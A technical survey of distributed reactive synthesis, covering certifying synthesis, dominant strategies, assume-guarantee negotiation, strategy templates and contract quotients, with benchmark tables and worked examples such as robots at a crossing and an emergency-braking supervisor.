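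For the priority rule, robot 2's certificate needs two states, "stay" and "go". It enters "stay" after any step at which robot 1 is at the crossing, and "go" after any other step. A strategy follows its certificate if the two produce the same visible outputs whenever they receive the same inputs.

This representation also needs a replacement for the formula Ψᵢ → φᵢ. Finkbeiner and Passing call a finite sequence of steps a valid history if the other agents' visible outputs match their certificates at every step. For example, under the priority rule, a sequence in which robot 1 arrives and robot 2 moves at the next step is not valid. Agent i must instead satisfy φᵢ on every infinite trace whose finite prefixes are all valid histories.

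A deterministic certificate fixes all of an agent's behavior that the other agents can see. If robot 1 later has to visit different machines, an engineer can compute a new strategy for it without changing robot 2's, but the new strategy must make exactly the same visible moves. In the journal version, Finkbeiner and Passing relax this restriction by allowing nondeterministic certificates, whose states may permit several outputs and several next states. In their example, agent 2 needs to know only what agent 1 does at the first step. A nondeterministic certificate needs two states, one for the first step and one that permits anything afterwards, whereas a deterministic certificate needs five because it must also describe agent 1's later outputs.

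Not every agent needs to consider every certificate. Agent j is relevant to agent i if φᵢ mentions one of agent j's outputs:

Rᵢ = {j ≠ i : some output of agent j occurs in φᵢ}

A third robot that never uses the crossing is not in R₁, since its moves appear in neither safe nor cross₁. The method can then replace Ψᵢ with only the relevant agents' certificates. The soundness proof still works, because a strategy that succeeds under fewer assumptions also succeeds under more. If the team can succeed at all, some set of strategies still meets the condition. It may not be the set originally intended, since a strategy that needlessly relied on an irrelevant agent's certificate no longer qualifies.

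### Searching within size limits

To find the strategies and certificates, Finkbeiner and Passing extend Finkbeiner and Schewe's bounded synthesis. Bounded synthesis looks only for strategies with at most a given number of states. There are finitely many of these, so a computer can determine whether any of them works. If none does, the search continues with a higher limit.

For each limit, the algorithm writes the question as a propositional formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make the formula true. The variables record which state of the strategy follows which and what the agent outputs in each state.

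The formula must also express that the strategy satisfies an LTL requirement on infinite traces. The algorithm first translates the requirement into a universal co-Büchi automaton. Such an automaton can have several runs on the same trace, and it accepts the trace if every run visits rejecting states only finitely often. For cross₁, the automaton is in a rejecting state while robot 1 has arrived but not yet moved.

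The solver then assigns a number to every reachable combination of a strategy state and an automaton state. The number must never decrease from one step to the next, and it must increase when the step enters a rejecting state. If the robot can wait forever, it eventually repeats a combination with a rejecting state, whose number would have to be larger than itself. A valid numbering therefore exists exactly when the strategy is correct.

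Certifying synthesis uses one copy of this formula for each agent and adds variables for the certificates. It also adds these constraints:

- Every certificate has exactly one next state for each input.
- Every strategy's visible outputs agree with its own certificate.
- Every strategy has a next state for exactly those inputs that the relevant agents' certificates allow.

The last constraint lets the algorithm reuse the numbering without changes. If another agent departs from its certificate, the strategy has no next state and the run stops. A finite run cannot visit rejecting states infinitely often, so it counts as correct. The algorithm then completes the program by filling in the missing transitions with the behavior in the agent's own certificate.

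This shortcut loses some completeness, because an agent that cannot see another's departure must still satisfy φᵢ after it. The algorithm is guaranteed to find a solution, when one exists within the bounds, only if each φᵢ is limited to variables that agent i reads or writes. All the benchmarks in the paper meet this condition.

Strategies and certificates have separate size bounds. A user can allow large strategies but only small certificates, which leads the solver to solutions where the agents may do complicated work but depend on each other very little. If the user starts with small bounds and raises them only when the solver fails, the solver finds the smallest interface first.

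One formula covers the whole team, so the agents' strategies cannot be computed in parallel. But this approach avoids the rounds of negotiation that iterative assume-guarantee tools use to settle on a contract. Finkbeiner and Passing report that the formula is usually still much smaller than the one for ordinary distributed synthesis.

### Measured results

Finkbeiner and Passing built their tool on BoSy, a program for bounded synthesis, and compared it with two other extensions of BoSy. Distributed BoSy searches for all the strategies at once and checks them together against φ. The other extension computes dominant strategies, which do not use certificates. All experiments ran on a 3.1 GHz dual-core Intel Core i5 with 16 GB of memory and a 60-minute time limit. The times for distributed BoSy are averages over ten runs because its solver's running time varied widely.

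| Task | Certifying synthesis | Distributed BoSy | Dominant strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch, 3 bits | 0.91 s | timeout | 6.40 s |
| Latch, 7 bits | 105.69 s | timeout | 15.06 s |
| Buffer, 2 senders | 2.72 s | 3,012.51 s | 10.53 s |
| Buffer, 3 senders | 122.09 s | timeout | 961.60 s |
| Shift, 8 inputs | 71.89 s | timeout | 19.38 s |
| Load balancer, 2 servers | 1.64 s | 2.39 s | none exist |
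| Adder, 3 bits | 106.45 s | timeout | none exist |
| Robots, tasks every 3 and 4 steps | 1.44 s | timeout | none exist |

Certifying synthesis works best when each agent depends on little of the others' behavior. In the adder, each agent handles one binary digit. It needs the previous agent's carry but not its sum digit, so the certificate can omit the sum digit.

For the load balancer, by contrast, the certificates must contain the agents' full behavior, so the only saving comes from splitting the specification. Splitting reduces the time from 1.89 to 0.98 seconds with one server and from 2.39 to 1.64 seconds with two. On other tasks that needed full certificates, the extra work of finding them outweighed this saving as the tasks grew.

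The robots task extends the crossing example by requiring each robot to visit its machine at every nth step. The certificates always have two states, for taking turns. A robot that visits its machine at every third step must track both a three-step and a two-step cycle, so its strategy needs six states. Its partner, which visits at every fourth step, needs only four because a four-step cycle already tracks the turns. Distributed BoSy must find a single solution that tracks all of these cycles, and the smallest one has 12 states. With visits at every third and seventh step, certifying synthesis needs strategies of six and 14 states and takes 374 seconds, while the joint solution needs 42 states and distributed BoSy times out.

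Finkbeiner and Passing designed this task to keep the interface small, so it shows the method under favorable conditions. Even there, certifying synthesis ran out of time with visits at every third and ninth step. For the latch, the running time rises from 0.94 seconds with five bits to 12.26 with six and 105.69 with seven. The tool takes the split of the specification and the size bounds as inputs, so a user who does not know the right bounds has to try several.

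The journal version measures the effect of nondeterministic certificates. For the tasks in the table that come from the first paper's general benchmarks, no smaller certificates exist, and the larger search space increased the running time by 11 to 23 percent on the biggest latch, buffer and shift instances. On a task resembling the five-state example, nondeterministic certificates reduced the time from 4.35 to 1.01 seconds with the task's parameter at 6. From 7 upward, the deterministic version hit the 60-minute limit, while the nondeterministic version finished in 429 seconds with the parameter at 20. The certificate stayed at two states throughout, and the strategies became smaller too.

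### Leaving the assumptions implicit

An earlier method, from 2014, needs no certificates. Damm and Finkbeiner, in *Automatic Compositional Synthesis of Distributed Systems*, compute strategies for one agent at a time by asking for less than certain success. They look for a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative in every situation. Formally, s is dominant for φ if, for every input sequence and every alternative strategy t,

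s satisfies φ, or t violates φ.

A dominant strategy may therefore fail, but only where every other strategy would have failed too. This amounts to an implicit assumption that the other agents leave the agent some way to succeed. Nobody has to find or state this assumption, which probably explains why the method is faster on the larger latch and shift tasks. But the method doesn't produce a separate statement of each agent's obligations to the others.

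Robot 1 has no dominant strategy for the goal safe ∧ cross₁ when both robots are at the crossing at every step.

1. If robot 1 never moves as long as robot 2 stays still, it violates cross₁, although a strategy that moves would have succeeded.
2. If robot 1 first moves at some step t, robot 2 might move at step t as well. The robots crash, although a strategy that waited one more step would have succeeded.

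So every strategy does worse than some alternative in some situation. Robot 1 needs specific information about robot 2's behavior, which a certificate provides. The load balancer and the adder also have no dominant strategies, bringing the total to three of the six benchmarks. *Dependency-based Compositional Synthesis (Full Version)* (2020), also by Finkbeiner and Passing, extends the method by computing strategies in the order of the agents' dependencies, so that later strategies can rely on earlier ones. This solves more tasks, but some still have no solution of this kind.

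Even when each agent has a dominant strategy, the strategies together can fail to achieve a liveness goal. Finkbeiner and Passing (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, illustrate this with two agents that must each eventually send a message, so the goal is again ◇a ∧ ◇b. Waiting for b before sending a is a dominant strategy for agent 1. If b comes, agent 1 sends a and the goal holds. If b never comes, no strategy of agent 1 could have achieved the goal. Waiting is dominant for agent 2 by the same reasoning, so together they can wait forever. For safety specifications, a combination of dominant strategies is always dominant for the team.

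One repair, bounded dominance, limits how many steps an agent may take without making progress, but the user has to choose the limit. If it is too low, every strategy passes the test, and if it is too high, synthesis becomes very slow.

The 2022 paper replaces the fixed limit with a comparison between strategies, called delay-dominance. As in bounded synthesis, an automaton for φ marks lack of progress with rejecting states. Roughly, strategy s delay-dominates strategy t if every time s leads to a rejecting state, t leads to one at the same step or later. Let b first happen at step ℓ. An agent that does a immediately is in a rejecting state for the last time at step ℓ, but one that waits for b is still in a rejecting state at step ℓ + 1. The immediate strategy leads to no rejecting state at that step or later, so waiting is not delay-dominant.

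Delay-dominant strategies combine correctly for many liveness specifications. The automaton must ensure that whenever a strategy is not delay-dominant, some finite part of its behavior proves it. One can then tell which agent is responsible, as with a violated "always" requirement. If the automaton meets this condition and the team can satisfy φ, delay-dominant strategies for all the agents together satisfy φ. Computing them takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, like ordinary LTL synthesis.

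This repair does not help at the crossing. Every delay-dominant strategy is also dominant, and robot 1 has no dominant strategy.

### Later work

A certificate commits the team to one arrangement, such as robot 2 yielding, and excludes others that would work equally well. The information-flow assumptions of Finkbeiner and colleagues leave open choices such as which robot yields.

None of these methods has made distributed synthesis routine. In 2024, three years after the first paper on certifying synthesis, Finkbeiner and colleagues wrote that no practical methods were known for synthesizing distributed systems.

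*Bounded Synthesis of Synchronized Distributed Models from Lightweight Specifications* (2025) also searches for small programs without using certificates. A designer supplies a local specification for each process and one global requirement in temporal logic. The algorithm looks for a program with at most k states for each process. Each program must meet its process's local specification, and together the programs must satisfy the global requirement when they run asynchronously. If the algorithm finds no solution, it reports only that none exists within the bound. The basic version tries candidate programs one process at a time and can handle only small problems. A poor choice for the first process can leave it stuck trying candidates for the others.

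## Reaching a contract by negotiation between agents

Certifying synthesis encodes the whole team in one formula, so a single solver must be given every agent's goal. An alternative is to give each agent its own goal, work out what it needs from the others, and make those needs the others' obligations. The global specification is then the conjunction of the agents' goals.

### Between cooperation and opposition

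In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007) use a mutual-exclusion problem that resembles the crossing. Two programs share a resource, and each uses it only in a part of its code called its critical section. The programs must never be in their critical sections at the same time, and a program that requests entry must eventually enter.

To request entry, a program raises its flag, gives the turn to the other program, and then waits while a certain condition holds. The unfinished programs P₁ and P₂ leave open which of eight candidates this condition is and whether a program ever makes another request. Synthesis narrows these choices and produces P₁′ and P₂′. A scheduler decides which program moves next, and it is fair if both programs get infinitely many moves.

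Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the two programs' goals. Chatterjee and Henzinger compare three formulations, each of which must hold under every fair scheduler:

| Formulation | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | P₁′ and P₂′ together satisfy Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ |
| Adversarial | P₁′ with P₂ satisfies Φ₁, and P₁ with P₂′ satisfies Φ₂ |
| Assume-guarantee | P₁′ with P₂ satisfies Φ₂ → Φ₁, P₁ with P₂′ satisfies Φ₁ → Φ₂, and P₁′ and P₂′ together satisfy Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ |

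The cooperative formulation allows a fragile solution in which both programs keep making requests forever and each waits while it is the other's turn. A program that has given away the turn gets it back only when the other makes a request. If an engineer later changes program 2 so that it stops making requests, program 1 may wait forever.

The adversarial formulation has no solution. Whenever program 1 is in its critical section, program 2 could pick a waiting condition that lets it enter too. Program 1 can prevent this only by never entering, which violates its own goal. But this formulation treats program 2 as more hostile than necessary, because program 2 would also violate its own goal, Φ₂, by entering at that moment.

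Under the assume-guarantee formulation, program 1 has to succeed only against behavior that satisfies Φ₂. The fragile solution fails this test because program 2 can enter once and never make another request, which satisfies Φ₂ but leaves program 1 waiting. The only one of the eight conditions that passes is to wait while the other program has its flag up and has the turn. The result is Peterson's protocol, a well-known solution to mutual exclusion.

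The third assume-guarantee requirement is necessary because two programs that both fail to meet their goals, like the two idle agents, would still satisfy both implications. To find a suitable pair, Chatterjee and Henzinger's algorithm first removes every state from which one program, with the scheduler's help, could meet its own goal while the other program's goal fails. It then checks whether the two programs can jointly meet both goals within the remaining states.

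*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that every adversarial solution is also an assume-guarantee solution, and every assume-guarantee solution is also a cooperative one. The 2007 algorithm lets both programs see all the variables. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information* (2014) extends the approach to programs that see only some of them.

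Here each agent assumes only that the others meet their own goals, which may not be enough. Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues (2020), in *Assume-Guarantee Distributed Synthesis*, point out that an agent with a trivial goal can meet it while obstructing the others. An algorithm must then find what else each agent should assume.

### Computing a missing assumption

In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) start from an unrealizable specification φ and look for an assumption ψ that makes ψ → φ realizable. For example, in φ = *out* U *in*, the system controls *out* and the environment controls *in*. The assumption ◇*in* works because the system can keep *out* true until *in* arrives. The assumption ◇*out* also makes the implication realizable, but only because the system can falsify the assumption by never making *out* true. To exclude such useless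 assumptions, they require that the environment be able to satisfy ψ whatever the system does.

Among the remaining assumptions, the natural choice is the least restrictive one, which allows the most traces. But there may be no single weakest assumption. Their example is

φ = (out U in₁) ∨ (¬out U in₂)

If the system can assume ◇in₁, it keeps `out` true. If it can assume ◇in₂, it keeps `out` false. If it can assume only ◇in₁ ∨ ◇in₂, it must choose its first output with no information about which input will come, and that choice may be wrong. Each assumption is sufficient but their disjunction is not, so no sufficient assumption is at least as weak as both.

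Robot 1 faces the same difficulty at the crossing. It can succeed if robot 2 moves only at even steps, or if robot 2 moves only at odd steps. Knowing that one or the other is true is not enough, because robot 2 may stand still until the step when robot 1 first enters.

An example by Majumdar and colleagues has infinitely many such alternatives. A system must guess in each round whether its environment will play heads or tails, and one wrong guess violates the specification. Any single infinite sequence of heads and tails is a sufficient assumption about the environment. Allowing a second sequence makes the assumption insufficient, because the system cannot know which one the environment will follow when they first differ.

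The difficulty disappears if an agent sees the relevant inputs before it acts. Sahin and Ozay (2016), in *SAT-based Distributed Reactive Control Protocol Synthesis for Boolean Networks*, study networks of components without memory, where each component reads its inputs and then sets its controls. The least restrictive assumption is simply the set of all inputs from other components for which the component can still meet its guarantee. Suppose component 2 must make its output y₂ true, where

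y₂ = (e₂ ∨ y₁) ∧ u₂

Component 2 controls u₂, the environment controls e₂, and component 1 supplies y₁. Since e₂ may be false, component 2 needs y₁ to be true. The algorithm makes y₁ a guarantee of component 1, removes component 2, and continues upstream.

Sahin and Ozay prove that this procedure finds a solution whenever one exists, provided that the global assumption and guarantee split into separate parts for each component and each component receives input from at most one other. On an aircraft power system with three components, the procedure took 42 seconds, while solving the whole system centrally took 336 seconds. The controller from the central solution generally could not be split among the components.

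For systems with memory, Chatterjee and colleagues settle for a good assumption. They compute it in two steps on the graph of the synthesis game:

1. Find the states from which the system and environment could satisfy φ if they cooperated. Forbid every environment move that leaves this set. This is the smallest set of forbidden moves that is enough for the safety part of φ without also ruling out acceptable behavior, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time.
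2. Choose some of the remaining environment moves and require them to be fair: if the environment has the chance to make such a move infinitely often, it must make it infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard. The algorithm instead starts with all the environment's moves and drops them one at a time as long as the rest are enough.

The researchers compute an assumption for a system that must eventually grant every request but may not grant immediately after a cancellation or another grant. An environment that always cancels makes this impossible. Assuming that the environment never cancels would solve the problem but forbid a legitimate signal. The computed assumption allows every trace in which the environment infinitely often refrains from canceling, and some others. The researchers could not express it as an LTL formula.

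### The negotiation loop

Majumdar and colleagues apply this computation to two agents in turn. Each agent sees its own state and the other's outputs, but not the other's internal state. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with no assumptions and no guarantees.
2. Check whether each agent can meet its goal and its guarantee under its current assumption. If both can, return the contracts.
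3. If either agent could not do so even with the other's full cooperation, stop and report failure.
4. Otherwise, compute an additional assumption for agent 1 and add it to agent 2's guarantee.
5. Compute the additional assumption that agent 2 now needs, add it to agent 1's guarantee, and return to step 2.

All assumptions and guarantees are safety properties, and an agent may break its guarantee only after the other has violated its assumption. The induction over time steps therefore applies, and any contracts the algorithm returns are sufficient.

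In their main example, two senders must each put one packet on a shared bus. If both write in the same cycle, both attempts fail. With the given deadline, a sender can succeed only in cycle 2 or cycle 3. At the start, neither sender can guarantee success, because the other might write in both cycles. The negotiation then runs as follows:

- Round 1, sender 1: It will succeed if sender 2 stays silent from cycle 3 onward. This becomes sender 2's guarantee.
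- Round 1, sender 2: It must now finish in cycle 2, which requires sender 1 to stay silent in that cycle. This becomes sender 1's guarantee.
- Round 2: Sender 1 can write in cycle 3 and sender 2 in cycle 2. Both can meet their goals and guarantees, so the negotiation ends.

Neither sender started with a priority. Sender 2 goes first only because the algorithm computed sender 1's assumption first.

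### When the loop fails

The algorithm may report failure even when the team could succeed, because it commits to one assumption at each turn and a different one might have led to a contract. Majumdar and colleagues suggest backtracking to try other choices but leave this for future work. The loop may also run forever, since each new guarantee can require another assumption. No algorithm could avoid both problems, because distributed synthesis is undecidable in this setting.

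The restriction to safety properties also loses solutions. Suppose agent 1 needs agent 2 to make a certain move infinitely often from some state. To turn this into a safety property, the algorithm requires agent 2 to make the move every time that state occurs, but agent 2 may be able to make it eventually and not immediately.

The researchers implemented the loop in a tool called Agnes. It can also simplify an assumption by tracking only the last few steps before a violation. The simplified assumption is stricter but often much smaller. The table gives the time for the shortest such window that worked, and measures each agent's guarantee by the number of states in its automaton:

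| Task | Agents' states | Time | Guarantee sizes | Time, simplified | Guarantee sizes, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 43 and 43 | 0.085 s | 6 and 11 | 0.066 s | 5 and 11 |
| Packets | 255 and 67 | 18.996 s | 40 and 99 | 0.312 s | 5 and 17 |
| Packets | 339 and 99 | 42.254 s | 47 and 129 | 14.967 s | 18 and 129 |
| Shared queue | 12 and 8 | 1.076 s | 62 and 13 | 0.065 s | 9 and 6 |

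Agnes found no contract in one of the eight packet tasks and three of the eight queue tasks.

### Strategy templates

*Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) gives a negotiation algorithm that always terminates and finds a contract whenever the two agents can succeed together. The agents share a graph in which each position belongs to one agent, who chooses the next move. Each agent's goal is a parity objective, which assigns a number to every position and requires the highest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. Any LTL goal can take this form, though possibly on a larger graph.

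The algorithm describes duties with strategy templates, which restrict individual moves instead of prescribing a complete strategy:

| Template | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unsafe moves | Never make them |
| Co-live moves | Make them only finitely often |
| Live group | If positions where the group's moves are available occur infinitely often, make some move from the group infinitely often |
| Conditional live group | Follow a live-group rule if a given set of positions occurs infinitely often |

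In one example, a factory robot must keep traveling between a machine and a supply point. Ordinary synthesis might return one fixed route, but a template requires only that the robot eventually move from each cell to a cell closer to its destination. The robot can therefore take different routes, or wait if another robot is in the way.

For each agent i, the algorithm computes a template for its own moves and an assumption template Ψᵢ for the moves of the other agent, j. Agent i's complete obligation is

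Ψⱼ ∧ (Ψᵢ → Φᵢ)

This has the same form as the condition used by Finkbeiner and Passing, with assumption templates in place of certificates. Any strategy that follows agent 1's templates works with any strategy that follows agent 2's. Either agent can therefore switch later to another strategy that follows its own templates without telling the other, whereas a deterministic certificate fixes all of an agent's behavior that the other agent can see.

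### A negotiation by hand

A small game shows how two sets of templates can conflict. A cart moves among four places, a, b, c and d. Agent 1 steers it at a, where it can stay or go to b or the loading dock c. Agent 2 steers it at b, where it can stay or go to d. From c and d, it always returns to a. Agent 1 must bring the cart to the dock infinitely often (□◇c), and Agent 2 must keep it out of d (□¬d).

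1. In the first round, agent 1's template requires it to send the cart from a to c infinitely often if the cart is at a infinitely often. Agent 1 cannot move the cart out of b. It therefore needs agent 2 to send the cart from b to d infinitely often if the cart is at b infinitely often.
2. Agent 2's template marks the move from b to d as unsafe. Agent 2 needs nothing from agent 1.
3. The templates conflict, because agent 2 may never make the move that agent 1 needs. The algorithm adds □¬d to both goals.
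4. In the second round, the cart can no longer leave b. Agent 1's template now marks the move from a to b as unsafe, and agent 1 needs nothing from agent 2. The conflict is gone.

Under the final contract, agent 1 must never send the cart to b and must keep sending it to c, while agent 2 must never send it to d. Agent 1 may still wait at a for any finite time before each trip. If the cart starts at b, the algorithm finds no contract, and no pair of strategies could meet both goals from there.

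### Why this negotiation ends

After a conflict, the algorithm replaces each goal Φᵢ with

Φᵢ ∧ □(W₁ ∩ W₂) ∧ ◇□¬(C₁ ∪ C₂)

Wᵢ contains the positions from which the two agents could still achieve agent i's goal by cooperating. Cᵢ contains positions that may occur only finitely often if agent i's goal is to hold. In the cart example, W₁ contains all four places and W₂ contains all but d.

Every conflict shrinks either the set of positions still allowed or the set of positions allowed infinitely often. With n positions, this can happen only finitely many times, and the whole procedure takes O(n⁶) time. The added requirements already follow from the two original goals, so they don't exclude any trace that satisfies both.

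The assumptions are equally cautious, because Φᵢ always implies Ψᵢ. This is consistent with the earlier example, where the system had to choose between ◇in₁ and ◇in₂, since an assumption can also depend on what the system has visibly done. There, the assumption can be that in₁ eventually holds if out starts true, and that in₂ eventually holds otherwise. Templates can express such conditions because they refer to positions in the shared graph, which record both agents' moves.

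The guarantee therefore depends on what the agents observe. Both see the whole position, so there is no information fork, and they move in turn. If the robots at the crossing took turns, each would see, before deciding, whether the other had entered, and a crash would be easy to avoid. Anand and colleagues mention that agents with partial views could follow the templates if they can see the information the templates require, but do not work out this case.

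*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends templates to the case where one agent and an opponent move simultaneously. In its example, a robot must enter a region alone, but an opponent can match any predictable move. The template requires the robot to give both directions a positive probability, so that it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Randomness would not help robot 1 at the crossing, where a single crash violates the specification. With simultaneous moves, combining templates for several goals can fail even when a suitable strategy exists.

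### Measured results

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck tested their tool, CoSMo, on 2,357 factory mazes with two robots. They compared it with Agnes on 120 instances, with a limit of 300 seconds and with goals that both tools can handle:

| Result | CoSMo | Agnes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that no solution exists | 1.67% | 36.67% |
| Did not finish | 0% | 13.34% |

CoSMo's method is complete, so the 1.67 percent of instances for which it found no solution have none on the shared graph. Agnes was usually faster when it found a solution. The comparison leaves out instances on which Agnes crashed. It also does not isolate the benefit of templates, because Agnes searches for controllers that observe only the other agent's outputs, while CoSMo's controllers observe the whole graph.

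Another experiment compared CoSMo with genZiel, a solver that handles all the goals centrally, on 2,244 games in which new goals arrived one at a time. CoSMo can combine a new goal's templates with the existing ones and negotiates again only if they conflict. With few goals, negotiation made CoSMo slower than genZiel. As permanent goals accumulated, more games became unsolvable, which genZiel detected quickly. CoSMo was clearly faster when five or six goals stayed in place and others came and went.

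## Calculating duties with contract algebra and optimization

Negotiation adjusts several agents' duties in turn, but if every duty except one is fixed, a formula gives the remaining one directly. This is common in engineering, for example when a company buys most parts of a machine and builds one itself. For numerical requirements such as speed limits, an optimization program can also choose the limits for all agents at once.

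### Composing and dividing contracts

The formulas are simplest for saturated contracts, where the guarantee G holds whenever the assumption A fails. Replacing G with G ∨ ¬A saturates a contract without changing which agents satisfy it. One saturated contract refines another when its assumption is at least as weak and its guarantee is at least as strong.

The composition of two saturated contracts describes what two agents deliver together:

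C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ((A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬(G₁ ∧ G₂), G₁ ∧ G₂)

The assumption is equivalent to (G₁ ∧ G₂) → (A₁ ∧ A₂), so the environment has to satisfy only the part of the agents' assumptions that their guarantees do not already ensure.

The quotient works in the opposite direction. Let C = (A, G) be the team's contract and C₁ = (A₁, G₁) the contract of the agents already present. The contract for the missing agent is then

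C / C₁ = (A ∧ G₁, (G ∧ A₁) ∨ ¬(A ∧ G₁))

The missing agent may assume everything the team may assume and everything the other agents guarantee. It must ensure that the team's guarantee and the other agents' assumptions hold.

One property makes this the right formula. For every contract X,

C₁ ⊗ X refines C if and only if X refines C / C₁

The quotient is the weakest sufficient contract for a missing component, so any other sufficient contract is at least as strict. Division of numbers works similarly, since 2x ≤ 10 exactly when x ≤ 10/2. In *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) recommend using the quotient whenever a designer needs to find a missing component, including when a design is partly finished.

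A contract X that refines the quotient is sufficient. The proof starts with an arbitrary trace on which the team's assumption A holds and every agent satisfies its contract.

1. The agents already present satisfy G₁, so A ∧ G₁ holds.
2. The new agent satisfies (G ∧ A₁) ∨ ¬(A ∧ G₁). The second part is false, so G ∧ A₁ holds.
3. The team's guarantee G therefore holds, and so does the assumption A₁ of the other agents.

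The two idle agents from the first section show what the quotient adds. The team's goal is ◇a ∧ ◇b, and agent 1 has the assumption ◇b and the saturated guarantee ◇b → ◇a. The quotient gives agent 2 the guarantee

(◇a ∧ ◇b) ∨ (◇b ∧ ¬◇a)

which simplifies to ◇b. Agent 2 must do *b* without waiting for *a*, and the deadlock disappears.

A person who writes an agent's duty by hand can easily forget the other agents' assumptions. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, describe a warehouse robot that needs a new steering controller. Its perception system locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly, because faster turns misalign the camera image and the laser scan. A controller could satisfy every requirement about reaching the dock and still turn too fast for the perception system. Tests that replace the perception system with a perfect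 substitute would miss this problem, because the substitute works at any turning speed. The quotient automatically includes the limit on turning speed. Damera and colleagues give the resulting requirement to a language model, which writes the controller.

The quotient ensures that a duty is sufficient, but not that the agent can realize it. At the crossing, for example, if robot 1's fixed duty is to move at the step after every arrival, robot 2 may have to wait forever.

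### Removing variables the agent cannot see

The quotient often contains variables that belong to other agents. An algorithm has to eliminate these variables to obtain a duty that refers only to the missing agent's own inputs and outputs.

Narter and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency-braking system. A supervisor reads the distance d to an obstacle and commands a speed u. The vehicle guarantees that its actual speed at the next step, ○v, differs from u by at most ε = 0.5 m/s. The safety target for the two together is

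○v ≤ (d − d_s)/Δt

where d_s = 1 m is the required clearance and Δt = 1 s is the length of a step. The target is about v, but the supervisor controls only u. The algorithm finds the supervisor's duty as follows:

1. The target must hold for every speed the vehicle might reach, which means every ○v between u − ε and u + ε.
2. The worst case is ○v = u + ε.
3. The duty is therefore u ≤ (d − d_s)/Δt − ε.

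At a distance of 5 m, the car may travel at up to 4 m/s, so the supervisor may command at most 3.5 m/s.

The calculation works only because it uses the vehicle's guarantee. If v could take any value, no command would be safe. Narter and colleagues call the surrounding conditions the context, written Γ. To eliminate a variable y from a formula φ, there are two exact solutions:

- ∀y (Γ → φ) is the weakest formula without y that ensures φ in this context.
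- ∃y (Γ ∧ φ) is the strongest formula without y that follows from φ in this context.

If an algorithm cannot compute the quotient exactly, it may strengthen the guarantee or weaken the assumption. The result still refines the quotient, so the duty remains sufficient. *Pacti* (2023) proves this and describes a tool of the same name that computes such contracts. The tool originally handled only formulas without time operators, and Narter and colleagues have extended it to GR(1).

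The supervisor's computed duty includes the speed limit and the vehicle's assumptions, for example that commands lie between 0 and 6 m/s and are at least 2 m/s in the "moving" mode. The target also requires the car to reach 1.5 m/s repeatedly while the road is clear. Since the car may be 0.5 m/s slower than commanded, this requirement becomes □◇(clear ∧ u ≥ 2) in the supervisor's duty, where u is the commanded speed.

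Pacti also confirmed that the existing supervisor meets this duty. The supervisor commands a stop whenever an obstacle is within 10 m, which is stricter than the one-step safety target requires. An engineer could replace it with any other supervisor that satisfies the computed contract.

Composing the contracts revealed a requirement that was missing from both. At distances between 15 and 20 m, the supervisor may command a speed in m/s as low as one tenth of the distance in metres, such as 1.6 m/s at 16 m. Speeds this low violate the vehicle's assumption about the "moving" mode. The composed contract therefore assumes that the "clear" signal appears only at distances of 20 m or more. Computing the quotient and the composed contract for the full system took 0.93 seconds in total.

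### Elimination over time and its costs

A GR(1) formula describes infinite traces, but each of its parts covers only a fixed number of steps ahead. Narter and colleagues' algorithm handles the initial condition, the rule and each recurring condition separately. It replaces "p at the next step" with a new variable p₁, "p two steps later" with p₂, and so on, which leaves a formula without time operators. An SMT solver, a program for formulas that combine logic and arithmetic, then eliminates the unwanted variables.

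The result is always a GR(1) formula, but it may be stricter than the exact duty. Suppose another agent guarantees that p is true infinitely often, and the missing agent, which controls s but cannot see p, must make p ∧ s true infinitely often. If s were false infinitely often, p might be true only at those steps. The exact duty is therefore ◇□s, meaning that s eventually stays true forever. GR(1) has no clause for this, so the algorithm returns □s, which requires s to be true from the first step.

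Handling the parts separately can lose much more. Suppose p starts true and then always equals the previous value of q. An agent that sees q but not p must keep s equal to p. It can do this by starting with s true and then copying q one step later. But the algorithm uses only conditions from the current step onward, and the current value of p depends on the previous step, so it returns "false", a duty that no agent can meet.

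To measure how often exactness is lost, Narter and colleagues tested the algorithm on 8,000 random problems that required strengthening a formula and 8,000 that required weakening one, and compared the results with exact answers on 1,764 traces. They found no unsound results. On nontrivial problems, strengthening was exact in 35.3 percent of cases and weakening in 78.6 percent. Strengthening was exact in 89.7 percent of the nontrivial cases where the hidden variables could always satisfy the context. The problems were small and artificial, so these percentages do not show how often exactness is lost in engineering.

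The running time depends mainly on the number of eliminated variables. In one family of problems with true-or-false variables, strengthening took 0.06 seconds to eliminate two variables and 27 seconds to eliminate six, and it exceeded the 600-second limit with eight. Eliminating eight real-valued variables from linear formulas took less than a second.

The researchers also compared their method with Spot, a library for automata that can compute the exact result. Both had a limit of 300 seconds:

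| Problem | GR(1) method | Exact method with Spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 recurring condition | 0.05 s | 0.003 s |
| 4 recurring conditions | 0.19 s | 1.12 s |
| 5 recurring conditions | 0.23 s | 62.3 s |
| 6 recurring conditions | 0.28 s | timeout |
| 4 eliminated variables | 0.71 s | 0.09 s |
| 7 eliminated variables | 137 s | 7.8 s |

Narter and colleagues designed these problems to be difficult for Spot after it had won on every problem in a first comparison. Spot also produces an automaton instead of a formula, which makes its output harder to use as a contract. On all 15 problems where they checked the GR(1) result against Spot's exact result, the GR(1) result was sound but stricter.

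### Splitting a numerical limit

The supervisor's duty was easy to calculate because the vehicle's contract was fixed. If no agent has a duty yet, someone has to decide how to divide the requirement.

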